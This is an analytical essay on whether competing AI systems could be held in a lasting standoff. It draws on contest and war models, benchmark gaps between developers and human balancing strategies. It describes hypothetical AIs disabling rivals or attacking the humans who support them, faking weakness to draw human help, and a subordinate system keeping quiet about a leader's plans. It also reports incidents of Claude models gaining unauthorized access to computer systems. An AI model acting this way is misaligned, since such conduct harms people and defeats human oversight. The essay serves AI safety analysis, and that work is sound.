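Being able to bargain may not keep rivals from fighting. *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) models any number of countries that know one another's strength and can make deals. Each country's strength changes partly at random and partly with how much it consumes. In this model, if the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and quickly spreads to all of them. This is probably because patient countries put a high value on the distant future, and a victory brings lasting gains while a deal divides only what is available today. An AI that expected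 to run for centuries might be far more patient than any government.

Krainin and Wiseman find that when patience is limited, peace is easier if countries are equally strong or if some mechanism preserves existing inequalities. The number of countries has no consistent effect, so adding AIs would not reliably keep the peace, just as it did not reliably raise the human power index.

### The condition for a lasting standoff

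A standoff is stable only if the rival that is behind grows faster than the one ahead. Equal growth isn't enough, because random gains and losses still add up.

The ten-unit contest lasts much longer if the trailing side tends to catch up. Suppose each side's chance of winning an exchange equals its rival's share of the units, so that the side trailing 6-4 has a 60 percent chance of winning the next one. Starting from 5-5, the contest then lasts about 584 exchanges on average, compared with 25 if a fair coin decides each exchange. With twenty units, it lasts about 556,000 exchanges, compared with 100. One side still wins eventually, but with many small units that could take too long to matter in practice.

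The trailing side has to keep this advantage at every lead that luck is likely to produce. A rival slightly behind may recover by copying the leader, but one far behind may no longer be able to use what it copies, or may have lost the hardware to run it. In that case, the contest would look stable for a long time, until an unusually large lead failed to close.

Whether a lead grows also depends on where new strength comes from. So far the winner of each exchange has taken a unit from the loser, but both sides can also grow by competing for new resources. Suppose A has 60 units, B has 40, and they split ten new units in proportion to their chances in the contest formula. At *m* = 1, A gets 6 of them and its share stays at 60 percent, whereas its lead would grow on average if the winner took units from the loser. At *m* = 3, A gets 7.7 of the new units and its share rises to 61.6 percent. At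 *m* = 0.5, it gets 5.5 and its share falls slightly.

AI developers mostly compete in this milder way at present. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, so a company can grow quickly without taking chips from anyone else. A and B could no longer grow this way once they had divided up all the energy and hardware that anyone could build.

A contest may become less even when both rivals grow by the same percentage. If A and B grow from 11 and 10 units to 110 and 100, their ratio stays the same, and so do their chances in the formula above. Papazyan uses another common formula, in which the chances depend only on the difference in power. In one version, A's chance is 1/(1 + e^(−0.1*d*)), where *d* is A's lead in units. A's lead grows from 1 unit to 10, so its chance of winning rises from 52 percent to 73 percent.

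### What widens and narrows leads in AI

A developer with better AI can use it to build its next model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives an indication of how much this may already help. The share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 percent a year later. Rivals can rent most of the same models, so a leader gains an edge mainly from using models it has not released.

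Computing hardware is less evenly spread. Bogaart and colleagues find that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Revenue pays for much of this spending. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year. Better models bring in customers, whose payments buy the hardware for the next models. The same feedback produces a single winner in Levine and Modica's model.

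A decisive strategic advantage is a lead that would let its holder overpower everyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argues that slow progress could produce one, as well as a sudden jump in ability. A leading project can keep its own innovations secret while using whatever the rest of the world publishes, sells or leaks. The rest of the world could stop this only by keeping secrets from the leader, which is very hard for a large coalition. Investors or a rich parent company could fund the project for years while it sold nothing.

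The main objection to secrecy is that, if progress depends mostly on hardware, energy and data, a project that sells nothing will have less money than its competitors and fall behind. To own more computing power than everyone else together, it would already need to account for a large part of the world's spending. Kokotajlo accepts that hoarding loses in the long run but thinks the short run may be long enough for it to succeed. He and his critics disagree less about states, since a major power could pull ahead without selling anything.

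A leader's choice between secrecy and revenue has turned out to be less stark, because developers now sell access to their models over the internet while keeping the parameters and many of the methods secret. This supports Kokotajlo's side of the argument, but rivals can learn from every answer a model gives to a customer.

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, is one of several forces that narrow leads. Employees carry knowledge when they change companies, and published methods spare followers the effort of finding out what doesn't work. Followers can therefore often manage with fewer resources. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a long simulated attack on a computer network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, about $46 with the later open-weight model GLM-5.2,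 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model got less far. However, copying can only bring a follower level with what the leader has shown, because the leader can keep some of its work secret.

### Measured gaps between AI developers

The leading developers have moved closer together since 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses scores from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In early 2023 OpenAI led Google by 1,322 points to 1,117. On the usual scale for such ratings, people would prefer OpenAI's answer about 76 percent of the time. By March 2026 Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other, and people would prefer the first-place developer's answer to the fourth's only about 53 percent of the time. Some of this narrowing may come from companies tuning their models to Arena.

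The leading company also changes often. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points. Google had reached 166, up from 157 in early September. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. OpenAI had responded with GPT-6.2 Astra by November 17, when Artificial Analysis (2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, ranked it second to Fable 5.2 on a different index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts the same two models at the top of Epoch's index.

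One developer may not lead at everything, either. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra first took the overall lead, it set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 points to 167. A lead in software engineering may matter more to a contest than the overall score, because software engineering is closer to the work of building better AI.

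The gap between closed and open-weight models is larger, and its size depends on the test. Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model on each day and finds the last date when no closed model was clearly better. AISI compares the two kinds of model on hacking tasks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, compared one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the best available. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also includes a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

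| Source | Period or date | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
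| CAISI | April 2026 | General ability, one model | About 8 months |
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning | About 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. Followers keep pace but don't close the gap. Chinese models have similarly trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI. The true lags are probably somewhat longer than the shorter estimates in the table because, as Epoch AI notes, open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and leading developers sometimes keep their best models unreleased.

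All of these lags also measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's level. A company six months behind by the first measure could need much longer than six months to catch up if it has a tenth of the leader's computing power.

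If progress speeds up, a lead that stays the same in months becomes a larger advantage in strength. New computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the strength of two AI systems grew at that rate, a six-month lead would make the leader 1.6 times as strong as its rival, and it would win 61 percent of contests at *m* = 1 and 80 percent at *m* = 3. If their strength grew tenfold a year, the same lead would make it 3.2 times as strong, and it would win 76 percent at *m* = 1 and 97 percent at *m* = 3. Faster progress could therefore make today's ordinary lags nearly decisive.

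The forces that now help followers may also be weaker between A and B than between companies. Companies lose staff to competitors, publish some of their methods, and have to show customers their best work to sell it. A and B would have no employees to lose and little reason to publish anything. The one behind could still try to steal from the leader, but the leader would be stronger and have strong reason to guard its work.

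## Supporting whichever side is losing

If a contest stays undecided only while the losing side tends to catch up, humans could try to help whichever system is behind. They would also have to withdraw that help once the system recovered. Levine and Modica extended their model of two rival societies to study this kind of help. In their model, such help can lead to a calm standoff, a long and destructive war, or no standoff at all, depending largely on when it starts.

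### An outsider joins the losing side

The extended model adds an outsider to the two societies that take units of land from each other:

1. The outsider has a fixed amount of power, which it can add to either society's own.
2. Each society has a threshold. The outsider joins a society when its land falls to that threshold and leaves when its land rises above it.
3. The two thresholds add up to less than all the land, so the outsider never has to help both sides at once.
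4. If the combined power gives the losing side some resistance, it loses more land only through a very unlikely event.

The outsider always adds the same amount, so the level of intervention depends mainly on how early it steps in. The table shows what happens when both sides can expect the same treatment.

| Level of help | Position of the losing side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffective | It still has no resistance | One side wins |
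| Weak | It can hold on but can't advance | Low-level standoff |
| Medium | It can hold on and then fight its way back | Long war |
| Strong | It gets help as soon as it falls slightly behind | Low-level standoff |

The last row follows Levine and Modica's discussion of real conflicts. Their formal definition of strong help is narrower. It covers only help that starts while the recipient could still hold its land alone, and two rivals can't both be in that position.

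An example shows why a medium amount of help is the most destructive. Suppose A and B share 11 units of power, and a side is safe from ordinary bad luck when its power exceeds its rival's by at least 5 units. A side that loses its last unit is permanently eliminated. Humans can add 12 units to either side.

- If humans wait until B has 1 unit, B fights with 13 against A's 10. This margin isn't safe, so B can still lose its last unit.
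- If they step in when B has 2 units, B is safe with 14 against 9. When it recovers to 3 units and the help stops, A is safe with 8 against 3. One unit goes back and forth.
- If they step in when B has 3 units, B is again safe. When it recovers to 4, A has only 7 against 4, so B can keep advancing until A is down to 3 units and gets help itself. The war ranges over everything between 3-8 and 8-3.
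- If they step in when B has 5 units, the contest only moves between 5-6 and 6-5.

Humans who started helping slightly earlier, hoping to improve on weak help, could therefore turn a quiet standoff into a long war. They would have to start much earlier still to make it quiet again. Early help also needs less power. In this example, 6 units are enough to make B safe at 5-6, but at 2-9 it takes 12.

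The promise has to cover both sides. If humans give medium help to B but none to A, the model predicts that B wins.

### How much power the balancer needs

Levine and Modica prove that the outsider's power has two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, no lasting balance is possible, and one side holds everything nearly all the time. Above the upper threshold, a balance is the usual state if both sides can count on help. Between the thresholds, either outcome is possible.

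The theorem does not guarantee an unbroken standoff, because "usual" refers to the share of time over a very long run, which can include victories that the outsider later reverses. The proof of the upper limit uses an outsider powerful enough to rebuild a side that has lost everything. Humans probably couldn't rebuild B if A had deleted every copy of it.

The expected time before the balance first breaks matters more to humans. Like the wait for a reversal of dominance, it follows the rule ε^−*R*, but *R* is now the total resistance along the easiest path to one side's defeat. With ε = 0.01, the expected time is about 100 periods if *R* = 1 and 10,000 if *R* = 2.

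The weaker side never has any resistance in this model, so help must at least make the losing side stronger than the leader. Humans with 2 units of strength out of 100 would have to act before the gap between the two sides reached 2 units, when the humans' power index also falls to zero.

There is a little historical evidence on how strong an outsider has to be. Levine and Modica note that England, Scandinavia and Central Asia each had about 5 to 8 percent of the population of the region they helped keep divided. Mongolia had less than half a percent of China's population, and China was usually united. Population is a poor measure of power here, though, since the Mongols once conquered China.

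In the ten-unit contest, the effect of help depends on both its timing and its strength. If each side's chance of winning an exchange equals its share of the units, the contest lasts about 9 exchanges without help. The table gives the average number of exchanges from a 5-5 start if humans raise the losing side's chance to 60, 75 or 90 percent whenever that side is down to a given number of units.

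| Help starts at | Chance raised to 60% | Chance raised to 75% | Chance raised to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 13 | 17 | 34 |
| 2 units | 24 | 55 | 334 |
| 3 units | 41 | 166 | 2,934 |
| 4 units | 54 | 353 | 16,601 |

Modest help that comes early prolongs the standoff more than strong help that comes late. Help that is both strong and early makes the standoff last more than a thousand times as long as it would without help.

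The model treats the outsider's power as fixed, but A and B would keep getting stronger. At 55-45, the gap between them is 10 percent of their combined strength. If human help is worth 20 percent of that strength today and stays the same while both systems double in strength every year, it could just close a 55-45 gap after one year, but only half of it after two. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) similarly assumes that a more capable AI depends less on humans and loses less in a conflict with them, while humans lose more. If that is right, humans could start above the upper limit and later fall below the lower one without making a mistake.

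### Whether the contestants can reach humans

In Levine and Modica's model, geography, climate or its own strength protects the outsider from both contestants, as the sea protected Britain. Humans would have no such protection from A and B, which could probably enter the networks that people rely on for electricity, communications and banking. Land in the model includes the people on it, so humans would be both the outsider and part of what A and B were fighting over.

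Current AI systems already cross some of the boundaries that would have to protect humans. A notice on the page of Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* refers to three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. These incidents did not involve a contest among AIs and are weak evidence about what much stronger systems could do, but they suggest that an ordinary network protects people far less than a sea does.

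If the leading AI system, A, can attack the humans who support the weaker side, it may prefer to disable them before defeating its rival, B. This would be risky when A and B are nearly equal. At 55-45, with human help worth 20, an open attack on humans would leave A facing a combined strength of 65. At 70-30, B and humans together have only 50, so A would have much less to fear from attacking humans, just when B most needed their help.

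Humans could achieve some separation by keeping reserve hardware offline and making sure that people can run power stations by hand. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems need still comes from humans, and preserving the human ability to penalize those systems if bargaining fails. These measures could make an attack on humans slower and harder, though it would still be possible.

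### What humans could give or withhold

Computing hardware is the most obvious form of help, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long it takes to supply.

| Form of help | Approximate lead time |
|---|---|
| Renting existing chips | Almost none |
| Buying chips | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
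| Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Some projects go faster. Quartz (2026) reports that xAI was aiming to bring its Colossus 2 site to one gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear power plant, in 12 months. Getting electricity can take longer than constructing the building. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives an average wait for power of four years in the United States.

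The losing side may not be able to wait for a new data centre. If the gap doubled every six months, a data centre that could close it today would close only an eighth of it when it opened 18 months later. Humans would therefore need a reserve of computing capacity that already existed and that neither system was using.

An AI company can gain access to existing hardware quickly. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic all of the capacity at its Colossus 1 data centre, with over 220,000 chips and more than 300 megawatts, within a month. The deal partly resembles balancing because, as Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) points out, it strengthened OpenAI's biggest competitor while SpaceX's Elon Musk was fighting OpenAI in court.

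In other respects it shows how hard balancing would be:

- SpaceX had hardware to spare. Axios cites a report that the company was using only 11 percent of the potential of its chips, and argues that it would not have leased them if it had been as short of computing power as Anthropic.
- The chips were better suited to some work than to other work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed architecture design*, the site's mixture of chips made it inefficient for training new models but workable for running existing ones. A rival that had fallen behind in training would have gained less from it.
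- The hardware went to a company that could pay. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, cites an estimate that Musk's own model, Grok, earned less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion. Owners who follow revenue will often strengthen the leader.

An analyst quoted by Roytburg expected the lease to bring SpaceX more than $2.5 billion a year in cash profit. Humans who kept a data centre of that size idle as a reserve would give up roughly that much a year.

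Humans can also weaken the leader. If A leads B by 60 units to 40, they could reach parity by giving B 20, taking 20 from A, or moving 10 from A to B. Cutting a power line takes far less time than building a data centre, but contracts can delay a withdrawal. Musk wrote that SpaceX could reclaim the hardware if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, though Roytburg found it unclear whether the contract included this. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026), which covers Anthropic's filing with US regulators, either company can end the enlarged agreement on 90 days' notice after an initial period, but 90 days might be too long in a fast contest.

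Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a quicker method. AI chips would carry a secure processor that enforces agreed rules, and would stop working without a valid operating licence. Groups of states could then disable much of one another's AI hardware. Aarne and Petrie don't expect this to happen regularly, but the threat of it would let states that were behind press the leaders to slow down or share their technology.

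Humans could hold similar licences over A and B, but only if the mechanism was in the chips before either system could prevent it. A would then have a strong reason to look for a way around the mechanism or to get chips without it.

Humans could also help a losing AI system in ways that depend less on hardware. They could grant AI systems legal standing to own property, sign contracts and sue, which would help the losing system rent equipment and pay workers. Governments could also freeze the leading system's accounts within days. But legal rights are useful only while both systems get what they need through courts, banks and willing sellers.

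Physical labour has similar limits. Technicians, electricians and drivers can stop work almost at once, but they need time to travel and train before they can work at the other side's sites. Their work would give humans strong leverage while both systems needed it, but would lose most of its value once robots could do the same jobs.

### Judging which side is behind

The model's outsider always knows how much land each side has, but humans would have to estimate the strength of two systems that might be better at different things. The latest AI systems are already hard to rank. *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, a comparison by the marketing-software company Improvado, found that one public index had the two tied, another put Claude ahead but within the margin of error, and a third put GPT-6 Astra ahead.

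Helping the wrong side by mistake shortens the contest because it strengthens the leader. In the table above, help that begins when the losing side is down to 4 units and raises its chance of winning each exchange to 90 percent makes the contest last 16,601 exchanges on average. If misdirected help gives the leader the same 90 percent chance, the average falls to about 1,400 exchanges when humans choose correctly nine times out of ten, and to about 166 when they choose correctly three times out of four.

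This calculation assumes that humans are equally likely to err at every split, which is too pessimistic about large leads. A split of 9-1 should be much easier to recognize than 6-4. But strong intervention requires humans to act while the lead is still small, when they are most likely to get it wrong.

Helping the losing side also rewards a system for looking weak. If A and B each have 50 units but A shows only 40, humans who give A 10 more will believe they have restored parity when they have given A a 60-50 lead. B would have a strong reason to expose the deception, as Brin hopes AIs will do to one another, but it would have the same reason to accuse A falsely.

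Humans could rely on measurements that are harder to fake, such as the number of chips or the amount of electricity a system uses. Aarne and Petrie consider limits on such inputs relatively feasible to verify. Limits on measured ability would be much harder to verify, because the tests would have to work even on a system that was trying to distort the results. But measuring inputs misses improvements in algorithms, so A could pull ahead without using more hardware. Each system might also try to persuade humans directly that it was losing.

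Even an accurate judgement can come too late. In Levine and Modica's model, at most one unit changes hands in each period, so the outsider always has time to react when a side reaches its threshold. But a successful cyberattack might take many units at once. If A knew the threshold, it could stop just short, prepare, and then take all of B's remaining units in one move.

### The arithmetic of repeated crises

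A permanent standoff has to survive every crisis. If each crisis independently has a probability *p* of ending the standoff, the probability of surviving *n* crises is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 1 percent, the probability of survival falls to one half after 69 crises and to 13 percent after 200. The standoff would have an even chance of lasting 69 years at one crisis a year, or about 16 months at one a week, which might be realistic for systems that act much faster than governments.

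A lower but constant risk only delays failure. At 0.1 percent per crisis, the chance of survival falls to one half after 693 crises. For the standoff to have a real chance of lasting forever, the risk must shrink fast enough that the chances of failure in all future crises add up to a finite number. If the risk starts at 1 percent and halves with each crisis, these chances add up to 2 percent, and the total risk of failure stays just below that however many crises follow.

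The risk of failure doesn't have to halve with each crisis for a standoff to last long enough for any practical purpose. Suppose the risk is 1 percent in the first crisis, 1/2 of a percent in the second, 1/3 of a percent in the third, and so on. The sum of these risks grows without limit, so the standoff eventually fails, but its chance of survival falls to one half only after roughly 10^30 crises.

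The risk might fall because humans learn from each crisis, improve their measurements and build up reserves. But A and B would learn too, probably faster. If the risk started at 1 percent and doubled with each crisis, the chance of survival would fall below one half at the sixth.

Humans couldn't easily stop helping, either. In Levine and Modica's list of conflicts, the wars in Vietnam, Angola and Lebanon each ended in victory for one side within about a year after outsiders withdrew. A standoff that depends on human help would need every later government to keep helping, including those that had never seen a crisis.

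A temporary standoff is much easier to defend than an indefinite one. Ten crises with a 1 percent risk each carry a total risk of just under 10 percent. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* suggests that human leverage could provide time to align AI systems with human goals. Balancing might be worth its risks to gain that time, even if it could never work indefinitely.

### Human casualties

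Levine and Modica compare death rates in conflicts since 1945, counting civilians, who made up most of the dead. The table gives some of their figures, with totals calculated by multiplying each yearly rate by the length of the conflict.

| Conflict | Type | Years | Deaths per 100,000 people per year | Total per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka, from 1983 | Low-level standoff | 26 | 20 | 520 |
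| Vietnam, from 1955 | Prolonged war | 20 | 170 | 3,400 |
| India and Pakistan, 1947 | Little outside help | 1 | 250 | 250 |
| Rwanda, 1994 | Little outside help | 0.25 | 6,800 | 1,700 |

Wars without much outside help were usually short, but they weren't always less deadly. In Rwanda, for example, most of the deaths came from a genocide. The comparison also can't show whether outside help made wars longer, since outsiders may have been drawn to wars that would have been long anyway.

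A standoff lasting 69 years would kill the equivalent of about 1.4 percent of the population at Sri Lanka's death rate, and nearly 12 percent at Vietnam's. Nobody knows what the death rate would be in a conflict between AI systems, but A and B would have good reasons to attack the power stations and networks that each other's hardware depended on, and people depend on them too.

*Expectations, Rivalries, and Civil War Duration* argues that rebels who merely expect support from a foreign rival of their government may keep fighting instead of seeking a settlement. *Blocking Resolution (2010)* adds that an outsider with its own agenda makes a civil war harder to end, partly because any settlement then needs its approval too. Human balancers would have such an agenda, because they would want neither side to win and might lose their leverage if the two sides made peace.

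Humans might choose medium help, the worst kind, to save resources. Levine and Modica assume that it takes fewer resources than weak help because it goes to a side that is still relatively strong. They also consider an outsider that prefers a prolonged war to a low-level standoff because the war keeps both rivals weak. If the benefit is large enough, this outsider gives medium help to both sides. An outsider across the sea might accept a prolonged war, but humans living among the fighting would suffer much of the harm.

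### One balancer or several

So far humans have been treated as a single party, but in practice one group of states might support A while another supported B. Levine and Modica analyze a game between two outsiders who each want their own side to win. As long as victory is worth more than the cost of medium help, the only equilibrium is for both to give medium help. The war then continues with no winner, and both outsiders bear the cost of their help. Divided humans could therefore produce the most destructive standoff even if no government wanted one.

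Levine and Modica argue that when more than two societies compete, one outsider can't consistently support the two weakest at the same time. Whichever of them lacks help can lose land through ordinary bad luck, and this continues until one disappears. With five AI systems, the number would probably fall to two before a human balancer could hold the contest steady.

Several outsiders could preserve more contestants if each protected a different weak contestant and withdrew its help as soon as that contestant recovered. They would have to follow this rule even when the contestant they were protecting had a chance to win.

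## Number of rivals, head starts and staggered capability

Humans would seldom have to rescue a losing AI system if no system ever got far enough ahead to defeat the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built the Lag-Attack-Defense model to work out how large a head start that would take. It depends on how long the leader needs to prepare an attack and how long its rival needs to prepare a defence.

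### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The first AI system able to seize power has a reason to disable any later system that could interfere with its plans. The later system therefore has a reason to protect itself. The model uses four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time runs from a system's creation until it pursues its goals on its own and can plan an attack or a defence.
- Lag time is how much later the second system begins its takeoff.
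- Attack time is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

If A is ahead, it can attack once its takeoff time and attack time have passed. B's defence is ready after the lag time, B's takeoff time and its defence time. The model gives both systems the same takeoff time, which therefore cancels out, and A becomes the outright winner if:

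attack time < lag time + defence time

An attack permanently disables a system that hasn't finished its defence and fails against one that has. If A needs 30 days to attack and B needs 20 to defend, B survives only if it is less than 10 days behind. If defence takes longer than attack, B loses even with no lag.

Nobody knows the lag, attack time or defence time, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat them as normally distributed and calculate the chance of a single winner. With a mean lag of 60, a mean attack time of 6 and a mean defence time of 3, a single winner is almost certain. If the means are instead 15, 30 and 3, in the same order, the chance is about 0.3 percent. This low figure depends on fairly precise estimates, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. Tripling them raises the chance to 18 percent.

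The next table keeps attack and defence as they are in the 0.3 percent case and changes only the mean lag.

| Mean lag | Chance of an outright winner |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 25 | 32% |
| 30 | 75% |
| 35 | 97% |

A standoff that looks very safe at a lag of 15 days is thus almost certain to fail at 35.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally expect defence to take longer than attack, at least when neither side has invested much. Suppose B's software has 100 flaws, and A and B each find one at random. There is a 99 percent chance that A has found a flaw that B hasn't fixed. Even if B has fixed 90 flaws and A finds ten at random, there is a 67 percent chance that B has left at least one of those ten unfixed. The advantage passes to the defence only when B has fixed nearly all the flaws. Human engineers could give every system a head start on this work by finding and fixing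 flaws before the system can act on its own. This would be useful even if no contest followed, because better-protected networks are harder for a misaligned AI to take over.

### What the model leaves out

The basic model makes eight assumptions:

1. The leader can only attack or pursue its other goals, and the follower can only defend or pursue its other goals.
2. Each attacks or defends as soon as it can.
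3. Each knows which of them is ahead.
4. There are only two systems.
5. An attack succeeds whenever the target has no finished defence, and never otherwise.
6. There is only one round.
7. Each chooses without knowing what the other has chosen.
8. The two can't avoid conflict by bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein drop the first four assumptions in later versions of the model. For a permanent standoff, the most important remaining assumptions are that there is only one round and that a finished defence always works. Together they mean that B only has to survive one dangerous period and is then safe forever. Real defences have to keep up with new methods of attack, and small risks add up here as they do over repeated crises. If each new method had a 0.3 percent chance of defeating B's defence, the defence would more likely than not have failed by the 231st.

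The all-or-nothing rule also removes any advantage from being stronger. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI takes nine months to go from human level to a crossover point, after which progress speeds up, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead then reaches superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover point. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive advantage. In the basic model this acceleration makes no difference, because only attack, defence and lag times count. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the acceleration would matter if the chance of victory depended on relative strength, and suggest adding a contest formula.

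They call the exclusion of bargaining a particularly important assumption. They defend it with an argument from the political scientist James Fearon, that rational parties may fight if they have reasons to mislead each other about their strength or if neither can trust the other to keep a deal. B gains nothing by making concessions to A if A will still benefit from attacking afterwards. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies a bargaining model to AI and humans and finds both problems especially likely in that case too. If deals can hold, for example because trade is very profitable, more than one AI system is likely to survive.

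Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model doesn't include humans. They think a conflict between AIs and humans would look more like a conventional war and would need a different model. When their model predicts several survivors, it predicts only that those AIs haven't disabled each other, and they could still all push humans aside.

### The decision to attack

An AI system that could win might still prefer not to try. In the later versions of the model, each system compares the value it places on winning (*W*), on attacking and failing (*F*), and on not attacking (*N*). It attacks if its estimated chance of success is greater than:

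(*N* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*)

Suppose A values winning at 100, leaving B alone at 50 and a failed attack at 40. It attacks if it thinks it has more than a 17 percent chance. Humans could try to raise this figure in two ways:

- They could make failure more costly. If a failed attack were worth −100 to A, it would need a 75 percent chance. The penalty could be retaliation or the loss of trade with the other systems.
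- They could make winning less attractive. If winning were worth only 60 and failure still 40, A would need a 50 percent chance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving AI systems goals that are easy to satisfy fully, or goals that put little weight on the distant future.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to attack in almost every case unless failure carries a substantial penalty, because with no penalty, any chance of success is reason enough to attack. They also expect the follower to defend itself if it sees even a small chance of success, because otherwise it risks losing everything.

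Designing an AI's goals in this way requires much of the control over training that alignment requires. A developer who could reliably make A indifferent to winning could perhaps also make it care about people. Penalties don't depend on control over A's goals, but somebody must still be able to impose them after a failed attack.

Letting both systems choose between attack and defence changes little as long as each knows its position. B will seldom attack, because A may strike first and B's attack succeeds only if its attack time plus the lag is shorter than A's defence time.

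Uncertainty about who is ahead has a larger effect. Suppose attack takes 30 days, defence takes 20 and the follower starts 15 days behind the leader. The leader would win by attacking, because it would finish on day 30, before the follower completes its defence on day 35. The follower would lose, because its attack would take until day 45 and the leader's defence would be complete by day 20. A system that thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the follower would therefore expect only a 50 percent chance of winning by attacking, and it risks destruction if it neglects its own defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that humans should keep AI systems unsure of their own position and of their rivals' abilities.

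This advice assumes that the systems can't bargain. If they can, hiding information could cause the war it was supposed to prevent, because uncertainty about strength is one of Fearon's reasons why a deal might fail. Secrecy would also be awkward for human balancers, who would have to hide their measurements of both systems from AIs that are probably good at hacking. And a system that received their help could infer that it was behind.

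### Small steps and wide gaps

Staggered capability could mean either that the systems differ in strength by small steps, so that each is almost as strong as the one above it, or that wide gaps separate them, so that the order is never in doubt.

A ladder is appealing because the system just below the top can still understand much of what the top one is doing. Oversight researchers have studied a related arrangement, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) found that such supervision often fails when the gap is large, and fails more often as the supervised systems get stronger. That work also starts from a model that people trust, whereas in a standoff the second-ranked system might notice what the top system was planning and keep quiet or join in.

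Wide gaps in capability would discourage the weaker systems from challenging the leader, but the leader could eliminate them. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a lag longer than the attack time always produces a winner. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also argues, without a timing model, that peace is stable when each side can see that it might be destroyed if it attacks, while large imbalances between human groups have generally ended badly for the weaker group. Humans who want a lasting contest therefore need to keep the differences in capability small, like the slight difference in rank between the Inca chiefs in Simmel's example.

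But a ladder doesn't protect every system on it. Suppose there are ten systems, each 10 days behind the one above, and that an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 5. The leader, A, can't defeat the next two systems, which are 10 and 20 days behind it, but it can defeat the seven below them. The ladder would prevent an outright winner but could still shrink to three systems.

The steps also have to get smaller as the systems improve. No winner emerges as long as the lag is less than attack time minus defence time. If an attack takes 30 days and defence takes 3, the lag must be under 27 days. If better AI halves both times, the limit falls to 13.5 days, and another halving brings it below a week. Open-weight models are currently several months behind the best closed ones, so using them as the lower steps would already make the lag much too long for attacks that take days or weeks. If attack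 is faster than defence, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect, even a very small lag could not prevent a winner from emerging.

### Who could hold the steps in place

The gaps in capability might stay small on their own. Beren expects this because extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns, physical limits slow the growth of hardware, and the leading competitors are already close together. But nobody would then be choosing the size of the gaps or be able to correct them if one developer made an unexpected breakthrough.

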